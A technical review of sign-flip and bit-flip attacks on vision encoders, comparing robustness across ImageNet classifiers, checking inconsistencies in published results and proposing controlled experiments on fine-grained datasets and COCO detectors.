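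The label matters because DNL's reasoning does not hold for the usual 8-bit encoding. In two's complement, flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps whatever its value. With a step size of s, the predicted rise in loss is

ΔR_i ≈ ½ (128s)² H_ii

The weight no longer appears in the formula, so there is no clear reason to sort a layer's weights by size. Size could still help indirectly when comparing layers, since a layer with large weights usually needs a larger step.

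An attacker could still negate a weight in this format, but it would take more than one bit flip. The number 90 is 01011010 and −90 is 10100110, which differ in six places. An odd number takes seven flips. If the 8-bit tests replaced w with −w in software, a result listed as five flips could need up to 35 bit flips in memory.

The project page says that DNL easily bypasses weight quantisation but describes no test, so it is a poor source for that claim. It also says that three flips remove more than 95% of EfficientNet-B7's accuracy, while the paper's tables give losses of 1.5% for DNL and 1.9% for 1P-DNL.

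A tester can check whether DNL's results hold for a particular encoder with integer weights by flipping actual top bits in the stored integers. The test should compare the weights DNL selects with random weights from the same layers and count every changed bit. Until someone publishes such results, DNL's flip counts are best read as results for floating-point weights, and comparing them with BFA's 8-bit counts does not show which method needs fewer flips.

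## Comparing encoder architectures on ImageNet

Ten sign flips chosen by DNL ruin some image networks completely and leave others with most of their accuracy. Galil and colleagues ran DNL and 1P-DNL on 48 ImageNet classifiers with every number of flips from one to ten, probably the widest comparison of architectures so far. However, the ranking of networks by robustness changes with the attack, and some of the paper's figures conflict with each other.

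### Fast and slow failures

The table gives AR under DNL, in per cent, for 16 of the 48 models. The number after a ViT's name is its patch width in pixels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AR(1) | AR(5) | AR(10) | mAR(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 75.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| MnasNet 0.5 | 67.7 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 1.0 | 69.4 | 93.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
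| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 87.3 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 93.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.9 | 22.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 92.1 |
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 56.3 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | 81.4 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 75.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7 | 23.0 | 76.7 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| RegNetY-32GF | 80.9 | 3.4 | 51.5 | 99.5 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 58.1 |
| Inception-V3 | 77.3 | 1.7 | 56.9 | 96.8 | 52.1 |
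| EfficientNetV2-L | 85.2 | 1.7 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 2.1 | 20.5 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 28.4 | 15.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 8.7 |

Eleven of the 48 models lose more than half their accuracy to a single flip. They include four of the five vision transformers and most of the small networks designed for phones (MnasNet, ShuffleNetV2 and the smaller MobileNetV3). ViT-Tiny/16 drops from 75.5% accuracy to about 0.2%. By contrast, ResNet-152 still classifies 52.9% of images correctly after ten flips, and EfficientNet-B7 classifies 63.3% correctly.

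Neither the phone networks' shared design nor their small size is enough to explain their weakness. Their convolutions filter each channel separately and then mix the channels, which Park and colleagues blamed for MobileNet-V2's fragility under gradient search. But EfficientNet and ConvNeXt also filter channels separately, and two of their larger models are at the bottom of the table. SqueezeNet 1.0 has only about 1.2 million weights but loses 12.9% of its accuracy after one flip and 37.1% after five.

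Shortcuts, which add a layer's input to its output, are not enough to protect a network. Vision transformers have them around every attention part and every MLP, yet most fail immediately. Among the older convolutional networks, the ResNets, which have shortcuts, hold up better than the VGG networks, which don't, with mAR(10) scores of 19.7% to 58.1% compared with 67.4% to 91.6%.

Patch size has no consistent effect on the transformers. ViT-S/16, which has smaller patches than ViT-S/32, loses less after ten flips (65.5% versus 99.7%), but the order reverses for the Base models, where ViT-B/16 loses 97.2% after the first flip and ViT-B/32 only 45.1%.

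### Testing the claim about size

Galil and colleagues compared models of different sizes in five families and found no clear correlation between size and damage. They add that most models collapse to similar levels regardless of size.

We can check this in their full results using the rank correlation, which compares the order of the models by size with their order by accuracy lost. It is 1 if every larger model loses more than every smaller one, −1 if every larger model loses less, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table uses the DNL results and, for the transformers, includes only models with 16-pixel patches.

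| Family, smallest to largest | AR(10) in that order | Correlation of size with AR(10) | Correlation of size with mAR(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 to 152 | 70.6, 76.3, 51.9, 72.0, 32.4 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| EfficientNet, B0 to B7 | 95.8, 99.3, 97.1, 98.6, 97.8, 22.2, 97.0, 25.0 | −0.48 | −0.38 |
| ConvNeXt, Tiny to Large | 61.1, 76.9, 28.4, 61.5 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| ViT/16, Tiny to Base | 99.7, 65.5, 99.8 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
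| RegNetY, 400MF to 32GF | 64.1, 65.8, 78.7, 85.5, 91.8, 82.9, 99.5 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Size does not predict damage across the families as a group, since some correlations are positive and others negative. RegNetY may be an exception. Its losses after ten flips rise almost steadily with size, and seven models in random order would give a correlation this strong, in either direction, about once in 80 tries. One such result among the table's ten correlations is not very surprising, but a large RegNetY is still worth testing before anyone relies on it.

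The claim that most models collapse to similar levels has much weaker support. After ten flips, losses range from 32.4% to 76.3% among the ResNets and from 22.2% to 99.3% among the EfficientNets. The 1P-DNL plot used to support the claim also appears to omit EfficientNet-B7, which lost only 27.0%.

The comparison does not separate the effect of model size from that of training. Before the attack, ResNet-50 has 80.4% accuracy, ahead of ResNet-101 at 77.4% and ResNet-152 at 78.3%. Deeper ResNets normally do better when the training is the same, so this ResNet-50 almost certainly comes from a newer training recipe. EfficientNet-B5 likewise starts ahead of B7. DNL also reaches a smaller share of the layers in deeper networks, because it is limited to the first ten convolutions. These are about half of the convolutions in ResNet-18 but only about 6% of those in ResNet-152.

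To separate these effects, a tester would need encoders of several sizes trained on the same data with the same recipe. They would also need to attack the same fraction of each network as well as the same number of layers.

### How the ranking changes with the attack

Compared with DNL, 1P-DNL gave a higher mAR(10) on 21 models, a lower one on 12, and practically the same one on 15.

In those 15 cases, which include all four VGG networks, four of the five transformers and five of the seven RegNetY models, the losses match to within 0.1 at every budget. The clean accuracies sometimes differ by a hundredth of a point between the two sets of results, which suggests that Galil and colleagues ran the attacks separately and that both attacks picked the same weights. For these models, 1P-DNL adds no independent evidence about robustness.

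ViT-B/16 is the most striking case in which 1P-DNL's extra pass weakened the attack. The first flip removes 97.2% of the model's accuracy under DNL but only 17.2% under 1P-DNL. The loss under 1P-DNL is then 84.9% after two flips, 29.6% after three and 90.7% after four. The random input probably didn't cause the gap at one flip, because Galil and colleagues tried ten random seeds on five models, including ViT-B/16, and saw little variation.

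However, the two attacks may have targeted different versions of ViT-B/16, since its clean accuracy is 84.53% in the DNL results and 85.10% in the 1P-DNL results. The timm library, which supplied many of the models, offers several trained versions of ViT-B/16, so different weights could partly explain the gap. Six other models, including EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNetV2-S, have similar mismatches.

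The extra pass in 1P-DNL sometimes chooses less damaging weights. On GoogLeNet, whose clean accuracy is 69.78% in both sets of results, the first flip removes 87.3% of that accuracy under DNL and 41.0% under 1P-DNL. On SqueezeNet 1.1, whose clean accuracies differ by only 0.01 points, mAR(10) is 73.6% under DNL and 36.1% under 1P-DNL.

An attacker who can try both DNL and 1P-DNL will use whichever does more damage. Only three of the 48 networks then stay below a 60% loss at every budget up to ten flips: EfficientNet-B7, ResNet-152 and EfficientNetV2-L. ConvNeXt-Base is slightly above that threshold, losing 60.8% after ten 1P-DNL flips. ConvNeXt-Large loses only 4.4% after five DNL flips, but 75.3% after five 1P-DNL flips and 99.6% after ten. EfficientNet-B5 loses 22.2% after ten DNL flips and 99.7% after ten 1P-DNL flips.

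The ranking of the networks changes again when the attack uses gradient search on real images. Galil and colleagues ran one such attack, BFA, on four of the networks as a baseline for their defence tests, with three runs at each budget.

| Model | AR(10), DNL | AR(10), 1P-DNL | AR(10), BFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 88.9 |
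| ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 93.9 |

ViT-B/16 loses more accuracy than either ResNet under DNL and less than both under BFA. In a separate comparison, BFA removed 30.1% of ViT-B/16's accuracy with five flips and 90.9% with ten. Some of the difference may come from the number format, since BFA normally attacks 8-bit integers, and some from BFA's greedy search. The 82.3% is not evidence that ViT-B/16 is safer than ResNet-18, since five DNL flips destroy its accuracy.

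In the same comparison, ZeBRA removes only 45.8% of ViT-B/16's accuracy with ten flips. ZeBRA needs batch-normalisation statistics, which a standard ViT lacks, and Galil and colleagues do not explain what they used instead. The result is therefore a poor measure of how well data-free searches work on transformers.

### Random sign flips

Many of the 48 models kept nearly all their accuracy after 100,000 random sign flips, but at least sixteen lost half or more of theirs. Network size may explain part of this difference.

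A fixed number of sign flips affects a much larger share of the weights in a small network than in a large one. Flipping 100,000 signs changes 8% of the weights in SqueezeNet 1.1, which has about 1.2 million, 0.4% in ResNet-50, and 0.05% in ConvNeXt-Large, which has about 198 million.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A layer's output is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, and flipping a sign changes that weight's term by −2wx. If a share p of the signs flip at random, and the terms are independent and average zero, then

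E[(Δy)²] = 4p × E[y²]

The typical error is therefore 2√p times the typical output, or about 4% of it for ConvNeXt-Large, 12% for ResNet-50 and 57% for SqueezeNet 1.1. These errors arise in every layer and can accumulate, so SqueezeNet 1.1 is unlikely to work normally, however good its design.

Galil and colleagues do not name the sixteen networks, so it is unclear whether they are the smallest. Plotting accuracy against both the number and the share of signs flipped would settle this. If a large network were among the sixteen, its design or training would be a more likely explanation than its size.

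The formula also shows why random flips are a weak test at the budgets used for targeted attacks. Ten random sign flips in ResNet-50 typically cause an error of about 0.1% per layer. DNL's ten flips remove more than 60% of the accuracy of most of the 48 models because they concentrate on a few large weights in early layers, where the assumption of evenly spread errors fails.

### Conflicting figures for DNL

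Other figures besides ResNet-50's DNL figures also differ between the full results and the comparison with other attacks. All the conflicts below are in the March 2026 journal version.

| Model, attack and budget | Loss in the comparison of attacks | Loss in the full results |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DNL, 8 flips | 99.7 | 40.8 |
| Inception-V3, DNL, 2 flips | 99.8 | 2.0 |
| Inception-V3, 1P-DNL, 3 flips | 99.1 | 76.1 |
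| AlexNet, 1P-DNL, 10 flips | 93.2 | 50.8 |
| VGG-11, DNL, 3 flips | 99.9 | 89.5 |
| ViT-B/16, 1P-DNL, 4 flips | 99.1 | 90.7 |

The gap is largest for Inception-V3 under DNL, where two flips destroy the network according to one figure and barely affect it according to the other. The 99.8% figure is probably the less reliable one, because the comparison of sign and exponent flips gives Inception-V3 the same ten-flip loss and mAR(10) as the full results. The gap for VGG-11 may be simpler to explain, because the full results are for a version with batch normalisation and the comparison may use one without.

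In all six rows, the attack looks stronger in the comparison with rival methods than in the full results. The cause could be different copies of the models, or a range of layers tuned for each network, since Galil and colleagues report that DNL works with any limit from one layer to ten. The full results are better for comparing architectures because they use one rule throughout and list every budget. The higher figures may still be real losses under other settings, so they are a reason to rerun the attack before calling any of these models robust.

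The headline count is also slightly off. Galil and colleagues write that 43 of the 48 models lose more than 60% of their accuracy at ten flips, but the full results give 42 for both DNL and 1P-DNL. The DNL count would be 43 if ResNet-50's figure were the 99.7% listed elsewhere instead of 51.9%, so the text may predate a rerun of that model. A difference of one model does not change the conclusion that most of these networks collapse.

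The DNL values for EfficientNet-B6 and B7 look like estimates, perhaps read off a plot. B6's losses are 30, 45, 55, 70, 85, 92, 95, 96, 96.5 and 97%, and B7's are 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20 and 25%. Every value is a multiple of 0.5, although the other rows use all ten final digits. The odds against this happening by chance in a single row of ten measurements are about ten million to one.

The 1P-DNL results for both models look like ordinary measurements, and they end close to the suspect ones, at 96.7% for B6 and 27.0% for B7. EfficientNet-B7 therefore seems to hold up well against ten flips, but only the 1P-DNL run supports this. The shape of its DNL curve and the mAR(10) of 8.7% that puts it last in the first table need to be measured again.

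### Where a transformer's sensitive bits are

DNL's success on transformers shows that their first ten layers contain dangerous bits. Finding dangerous bits in later layers requires an attack that searches every layer, such as BFA. *What Makes Vision Transformers Robust Towards Bit-Flip Attack?* (Zhou, Kundu et al., 2024) ran such attacks on vision transformers and found that the flips are concentrated in the classification layer and in the MLP layers of the first and last few blocks.

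A workshop version of the study, *What makes vision transformers robust towards bit-flip attack?* by Zhou, Kundu and Beerel, differs on the layer type, placing the flips in the attention layers. Both versions place them in the first and last blocks, so that finding deserves more confidence than the choice between attention and MLP.

The results for the first blocks agree with DNL's. Zhou and colleagues also found that protecting the first blocks weakened the attack more than any other defence they examined. If the flips in those blocks had been incidental, protecting the blocks should have made little difference, because the search could have flipped bits elsewhere.

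The flips in the last blocks and the classification layer look harder to reconcile with DNL's results, because flipping the largest weights in the last ten layers of ShuffleNetV2 had almost no effect. But those weights were chosen by size, and a large weight in a late layer may belong to a feature that hardly affects the output. BFA measures the effect on the output directly, so it can find the late weights that matter. The evidence is therefore compatible with a transformer having sensitive bits at both ends and DNL finding only those near the start.

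When an encoder is reused, a new head replaces the classification layer, so a flip count from an attack on the whole classifier may overstate the danger to the encoder. Repeating the search with the head excluded and reporting that count separately fixes this.

*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) reports tests of random faults in ImageNet transformers with 8-bit weights. Each test flipped the same share of bits in a single transformer block and was repeated ten times. In the two ViT-Large models, which have 24 blocks, the three most sensitive were blocks 1, 2 and 24 in one model and blocks 1, 2 and 22 in the other. In ViT-Base models, the early and middle blocks were all fairly sensitive.

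Among the matrices in ViT-B/16's blocks, the attention output matrix in the first block and the MLP matrices in blocks 4 to 9 stood out. At a fixed error rate, a matrix with more weights receives more flips, and the MLP holds about two-thirds of a block's weights, so its size explains some of its share of the damage. The attention output matrix is the smallest of the four in a block, with about 590,000 weights, so its prominence in the first block is better evidence of real sensitivity.

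The researchers also removed one block at a time, passing its input straight through to the next. The loss in accuracy across blocks resembled the damage from bit flips, with high sensitivity in the first block and around blocks 8 and 9. Faults apparently do more damage in blocks that contribute more to the final prediction.

These studies' results conflict on how size affects the robustness of transformers. Zhou and colleagues found larger models less robust to targeted flips. Baradaran and colleagues reported the same for random faults in nine transformers fine-tuned or trained for CIFAR-10. But *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis* found that larger ImageNet models with smaller patches tended to tolerate higher error rates.

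Larger models receive more bit flips at a given error rate. This may account for part of the extra damage that Baradaran and colleagues saw, but it cannot explain why the 8-bit models became more tolerant as they grew. One possible cause of the disagreement is the number format, because each additional 32-bit weight adds exponent bits that could disrupt the whole network if flipped, while an 8-bit weight adds none.

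Baradaran and colleagues also found that Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small windows of the image, lost accuracy more abruptly than plain ViTs and DeiTs. They suggest that something in Swin's architecture is responsible, but did not test which part. Swin-Tiny has about 28 million weights and ViT-Tiny under 6 million, so Swin-Tiny received about five times as many flips. The Base models are nearly equal in size, so they give a fairer comparison.

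### Self-supervised and image-text encoders

The 48 classifiers Galil and colleagues tested are standard models trained with class labels. Many current systems instead use self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, or encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of targeted weight corruption in any of these four encoders, although a less visible one may exist.

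The nearest studies corrupt other parts of a system or test a different kind of robustness. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images, but flips bits in the part that processes language. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A few chosen flips could reduce the robot's success rate to 0%, while hundreds of random ones did no harm. The damaging bits were mostly in the layers that generate the movements, so the results are limited evidence of how fragile the image encoder is.

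*Dithering Defense* (2026) tests DINOv2 and a frozen SigLIP encoder on tasks from classification to depth estimation, but it alters only the images, not the weights.

The ViT-B/16 in the DNL tests, which was trained with labels, collapsed after a single flip. A DINOv3 ViT-B also has twelve blocks and about 86 million weights. The collapse is a good reason to test a DINOv3 or CLIP encoder early, with sign flips in several ranges of layers. It does not predict how many flips that encoder would survive, because DNL depends on which weights grew large in training, and the labels, the data and the training recipe all influence that.

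## Measuring damage on fine-grained classification

People usually reuse an encoder on smaller, more specialised datasets than ImageNet, and sign flips cause severe damage there too. Galil and colleagues tested DNL and 1P-DNL on three networks adapted to four such datasets, and report that five DNL flips removed at least 85% of the accuracy in every combination. On ImageNet, five DNL flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by only 40.4%, so the network looks more fragile after adaptation. The published details don't explain why, but a controlled comparison could show the reason.

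### The four datasets

FGVC-Aircraft and Stanford Cars are fine-grained in the strict sense. In FGVC-Aircraft, for instance, a network must tell a Boeing 737-700 from a 737-800. Food-101 is a mixed case, because steak and filet mignon are easy to confuse but sushi and pancakes are not. DTD isn't fine-grained, because its classes are words for textures, such as "striped" and "bubbly", and one class can include fabric, animals and buildings.

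| Dataset | Classes | Images | Test images | Margin of error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 10,000 | 3,333 | ±1.7 points |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 16,185 | 8,041 | ±1.1 points |
| Food-101 | 101 | 101,000 | 25,250 | ±0.6 points |
| DTD | 47 | 5,640 | 1,880 | ±2.3 points |

The last column gives a 95% interval, which assumes the test images are independent. The interval is narrow compared with a drop of 85%, but on DTD its width could exceed the difference between two encoders that lose 5% and 7%.

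For two of the datasets, a report should state which version of the test it used. FGVC-Aircraft groups its 100 variants into 70 families, and classifying by family is easier. DTD comes with ten standard splits into training, validation and test sets, so two papers that report results on "the DTD test set" may have used different images.

### What the experiment found

The three networks are EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3-Large and ResNet-50, all convolutional. Pairing each with four datasets gives twelve classifiers. Galil and colleagues report a loss of at least 85% after five DNL flips and at least 90% after four 1P-DNL flips. They add that one or two flips already cause a collapse on all four datasets.

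The thresholds are the only numbers Galil and colleagues give for these datasets. The other results are in plots, some averaged over the three networks and some with a curve for each. The captions for the plots with separate curves don't say whether the attack was DNL or 1P-DNL. The main text points to an appendix for complete results by model, but the tables there cover only ImageNet. Galil and colleagues describe a steep drop on each dataset and don't identify any dataset or network as more robust than the rest. Readers can't rank them from the thresholds either, since a loss of "at least 85%" could be 86% on one dataset and 99% on another.

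What the thresholds apply to is also slightly unclear. The 2026 text gives them for the "model/dataset combinations shown", right after introducing the averaged plots. In the 2025 version, Galil and colleagues state that the thresholds hold for all models on all datasets, so they probably apply to each network separately. If 85% were instead an average across the three networks, and the other two had each lost 99%, ResNet-50 could have lost as little as 57%.

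Galil and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits a basic weakness in what networks learn rather than a quirk of one dataset or architecture. The evidence is better for datasets than for architectures, because the three networks were already easy targets. In the full ImageNet results, only 17 of the 48 models lose 90% or more after four 1P-DNL flips, and those 17 include all three. The chance of three randomly chosen models all being in that group is about 4%. ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B7, which lose 13.7% and 7.9% under the same attack, or a vision transformer with small patches, such as ViT-S/16, would have been a harder test.

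They also don't describe a random-flip control on the four datasets, so these results can't show how much of the damage depends on DNL's choice of weights.

### The same networks on ImageNet

The table gives AR on ImageNet, in per cent, for the same three architectures.

| Network and attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, DNL | 23.0 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 41.6 | 76.7 |
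| MobileNetV3-Large, DNL | 23.1 | 81.3 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| ResNet-50, DNL | 6.7 | 6.6 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| Mean of the three, DNL | 17.6 | 45.5 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 71.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 1P-DNL | 17.6 | 27.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| MobileNetV3-Large, 1P-DNL | 13.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, 1P-DNL | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Mean of the three, 1P-DNL | 43.3 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

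Only the DNL results suggest that adaptation makes a network more vulnerable. Under 1P-DNL, all three networks lose at least 99.6% on ImageNet after four flips, so a loss of "at least 90%" on other datasets could be the same or slightly smaller.

Under DNL, the result for MobileNetV3-Large is also consistent with no change. EfficientNet-B0's loss rises from 76.7% to at least 85%, a modest gap given that its loss falls by 11 points between three and four flips and then climbs by 35. The loss for the remaining network, ResNet-50, more than doubles. If the 85% were an average, it would still exceed the ImageNet average of 71.3%, but the evidence for ResNet-50 in particular would be much weaker.

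### Why ResNet-50 might do worse after adaptation

Galil and colleagues don't say whether they froze the encoders or fine-tuned them, which is the most important missing detail. They also don't give the training recipe or the clean accuracies on the four datasets.

If the ResNet-50 encoder was frozen and came from the same file as the one in the ImageNet table, DNL would have flipped the same five weights for every dataset, because it selects weights in the first ten layers by size alone. The difference between 40.4% and 85% would then come entirely from the images and the new heads. If the encoder was fine-tuned, its weights changed too, and the experiment compares five different networks.

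The adapted networks may have started from a different set of ResNet-50 weights than the one behind the ImageNet results. The clean accuracy on Galil and colleagues' project page is lower than the one in their ImageNet results, and it matches an older, widely used set of weights. If the adapted networks were built from that older set, DNL would have flipped different weights from the start. The evidence for this is thin, because the project page doesn't mention the four datasets and is unreliable on other figures. Anyone repeating the test can remove the doubt by recording a hash of the starting file.

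Early layers tend to change less than later ones during fine-tuning, so DNL's list of the largest early weights may stay nearly the same. An easy check is to run the ranking on the pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints and count the weights that appear in both lists. If the lists match, any extra damage must come from how the network responds to flipping those weights.

Batch normalisation can cause this, because it divides each feature by a stored standard deviation, which fine-tuning normally updates to fit the new images. If a flip shifts a feature by 2 and the stored standard deviation is 1, the next layer receives an error of 2. If the new images are more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the error grows to 4. Pictures of cars probably vary less than ImageNet photographs in some features but may vary more in others. This can happen even in an encoder that its user believes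 is frozen, because common training software keeps updating the stored statistics unless the user switches that off separately.

**Narrower margins between classes.** Let z be the encoder's features, and u_a and u_b the weights that a linear head gives to classes a and b. Leaving out constant terms, the head prefers a to b as long as

(u_a − u_b) · z > 0

If corruption changes the features from z to z + δ, the head still ranks the correct class a above class b only if (u_a − u_b) · (z + δ) is positive. Suppose an encoder has two features, the first separating cars from boats and the second separating two car models, with values of 10 and 0.5 for one picture. A few bit flips lower both values by 1, which moves the feature vector by only 14% of its length. The first feature is now 9, so the head still recognises a car, but the second is −0.5, so it names the wrong model.

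Small margins between classes could matter most for ResNet-50 under DNL. After five flips it still classifies 47.9% of ImageNet images correctly, so its features must be damaged but usable. A task that depends on small differences between classes could therefore fail well before one that depends on large differences. MobileNetV3-Large has already lost 96.8% of its ImageNet accuracy, so margins can explain little of its failure on a fine-grained task.

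DTD is evidence against narrow margins as the full explanation, since its classes aren't close relatives of each other and it clears the same 85% threshold. But DNL could damage texture classification for a separate reason, because it attacks early convolution filters, which Galil and colleagues note pick out generic edges and textures. The margin explanation is also more convincing if the encoders were frozen, because fine-tuning trains an encoder to push similar classes apart.

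The same AR can leave very different accuracies, depending on clean accuracy. On Stanford Cars, a loss of 85% would leave Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 with 6.7% accuracy if frozen and 13.7% if fine-tuned. Low clean accuracy may also indicate that many correct predictions had narrow margins, so that a small disturbance would overturn a large share of them.

The choice of scale explains almost none of the gap between ImageNet and the four datasets. If random guessing counts as a 100% loss, the loss on ImageNet rises from 40.4% to 40.5% and the 85% loss on the four datasets rises by roughly one to three points, so the gap widens slightly.

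Of these explanations, we can rule out only the scale from the published figures. Starting weights and fine-tuning are the first to eliminate, because either would mean that the ImageNet and fine-grained results come from different encoders, and we could then learn little about fine-grained tasks by comparing them.

### A controlled comparison

A fair test holds the encoder and the flips fixed and changes only the task:

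1. Take one published encoder file, record its hash, and freeze it, including the stored statistics in any batch normalisation.
2. Train a separate linear head for each dataset on the clean features, with the same number of training images per class.
3. Choose the flips once, without using any of the datasets, and save their positions.
4. Make one corrupted copy of the encoder for each k, and run every test set through every copy with the heads unchanged.
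5. Repeat with random sign flips from the same layers, under the same limit of one flip per kernel, for at least 100 draws.
6. Report clean accuracy, accuracy after the flips, and the loss on the guessing-adjusted scale.

The classification heads have to stay as they were before the corruption, because the aim is to measure how a deployed system performs when its memory is corrupted. Training a new head on the damaged features is also useful, but it measures how much information survives in them.

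DNL satisfies the third step automatically. 1P-DNL uses the sum of class scores, which depends on the head, so it satisfies the step only if a fixed random weighting of the features replaces that sum. To satisfy it with BFA, a tester could use a batch of ImageNet images and the original ImageNet head, then keep only the flips that fall in the encoder.

The best flip budgets damage the encoder only partially, even if the results are less dramatic to report. If the flips destroy the encoder completely, accuracy on every task falls close to chance, and the comparison can't reveal differences between the tasks. On ResNet-50, one 1P-DNL flip is already too much, while three to five DNL flips leave ImageNet accuracy at an intermediate level.

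The following figures are invented to show how to read such a test. They are percentages for a single frozen encoder after five flips.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | After chosen flips | After random flips (mean) | AR, chosen flips | Adjusted loss, chosen flips | Adjusted loss, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.0 | 48.0 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 0.1 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 80.0 | 81.6 | 1.0 |
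| Stanford Cars | 60.0 | 12.0 | 59.4 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 1.0 |
| Food-101 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 0.4 |
| DTD | 70.0 | 35.0 | 69.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 0.3 |

The adjusted loss for FGVC-Aircraft is the 40-point drop in accuracy divided by 49, the difference between the clean accuracy of 50% and the 1% expected from guessing. The adjustment changes the losses here by less than two percentage points.

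Every row in this example uses the same damaged encoder, so differences in starting weights or fine-tuning can't explain why aircraft and cars lose about 80% while ImageNet loses 40%. The small losses from random flips also show that the choice of weights mattered. If random flips in the same layers had reduced Stanford Cars accuracy to 30%, we should instead conclude that the car classifier is sensitive to almost any fault in the early layers.

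If all four datasets instead lost about 40%, like ImageNet, the published gap for ResNet-50 would most likely come from fine-tuning or from a different starting file. If all four lost about 80%, including DTD, the cause would have to be something the new tasks share, such as heads trained on far fewer images than the ImageNet head.

The invented result fits the idea of narrow margins but doesn't prove it, since aircraft and cars also have the lowest clean accuracy. Two simple checks would help. The first scores the same aircraft predictions by family instead of variant. If the accuracy loss shrinks by much more than it would with random wrong answers, the corrupted encoder is mostly confusing closely related variants. The second compares the accuracy loss on ImageNet's dog breeds, about 120 of its 1,000 classes, with the loss on its other classes, which keeps the encoder, the head and the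 flips identical.

A more direct check measures the margin of each image. For a correct answer a with runner-up b, the smallest relative change in the features that could make b overtake a is

(u_a − u_b) · z / (‖u_a − u_b‖ × ‖z‖)

A tester can compare test images with similar margins across all the datasets. If car images and ImageNet images with the same margin fail equally often, margins explain the difference between the datasets. If the car images still fail more often, the flips are probably damaging features that are especially important to the car head.

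Fine-tuned encoders need a second round of tests, with several training runs per dataset because two runs can end in different weights. Choosing new flips for each fine-tuned copy measures how fragile that copy is, while reusing the positions chosen on the original encoder tests whether an attacker needs to see the fine-tuned weights.

The design extends to other common fine-grained datasets, such as CUB-200-2011 (200 bird species) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 cat and dog breeds). Flowers-102 needs one adjustment because its test classes differ greatly in size. A broken network that always predicts the largest class would score about 3.9%, nearly four times the 1% expected from guessing uniformly among the 102 classes. Averaging accuracy over classes brings the score for any constant prediction back to 1%.

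## Testing whether the damage carries to other tasks and models

Researchers who report that weight corruption "transfers" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test. They may have rerun an attack method on a new model and found that it worked there too. They may have chosen bit positions on one model and flipped the same positions in a second model built on the same encoder, which is coordinate transfer. Or they may have changed weights before or during fine-tuning and found that the harm remained afterwards.

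| Claim | Where the tester chooses the flips | When the flips happen | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works when rerun | On the model under test | After training | Random flips at the same bit position and in the same layers |
| The same positions damage another model | On the public encoder | After the second model's training | Random flips, and a fresh search on the second model |
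| The change survives fine-tuning | On the public encoder or a private copy | Before or during fine-tuning | The same fine-tuning without the flips |

A company that fine-tunes a public encoder and keeps the result private should care most about coordinate transfer, because an outsider who cannot read the private weights cannot search them and would have to reuse coordinates found in the public encoder. Most published results come from rerunning the search instead. These include the tests on cars, aircraft, food and textures, although those tests also measure coordinate transfer if the encoders were frozen.

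### Detection and segmentation

Galil and colleagues attacked three detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with boxes and outlines for 80 kinds of object. Two were Mask R-CNN models and the third was YOLOv8-seg, a faster design from Ultralytics. The attacks flipped weight signs only in the encoder.

A detector has to find each object as well as name it, so accuracy alone is not enough to score it. Testers compare a predicted box with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. If a 10-by-10 box sits 2 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 80 pixels and cover 120, which gives 0.67, enough to count as a match at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.75. Average precision (AP) summarises how many objects the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises, and the usual COCO score averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to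 0.95. Mask AP compares outlines in the same way. Random guessing scores almost 0, so corruption can cause a loss of AP near 100%, and the loss needs no adjustment for chance.

| Detector and encoder | Score | Clean | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Box AP | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask AP | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Box AP | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
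| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Mask AP | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
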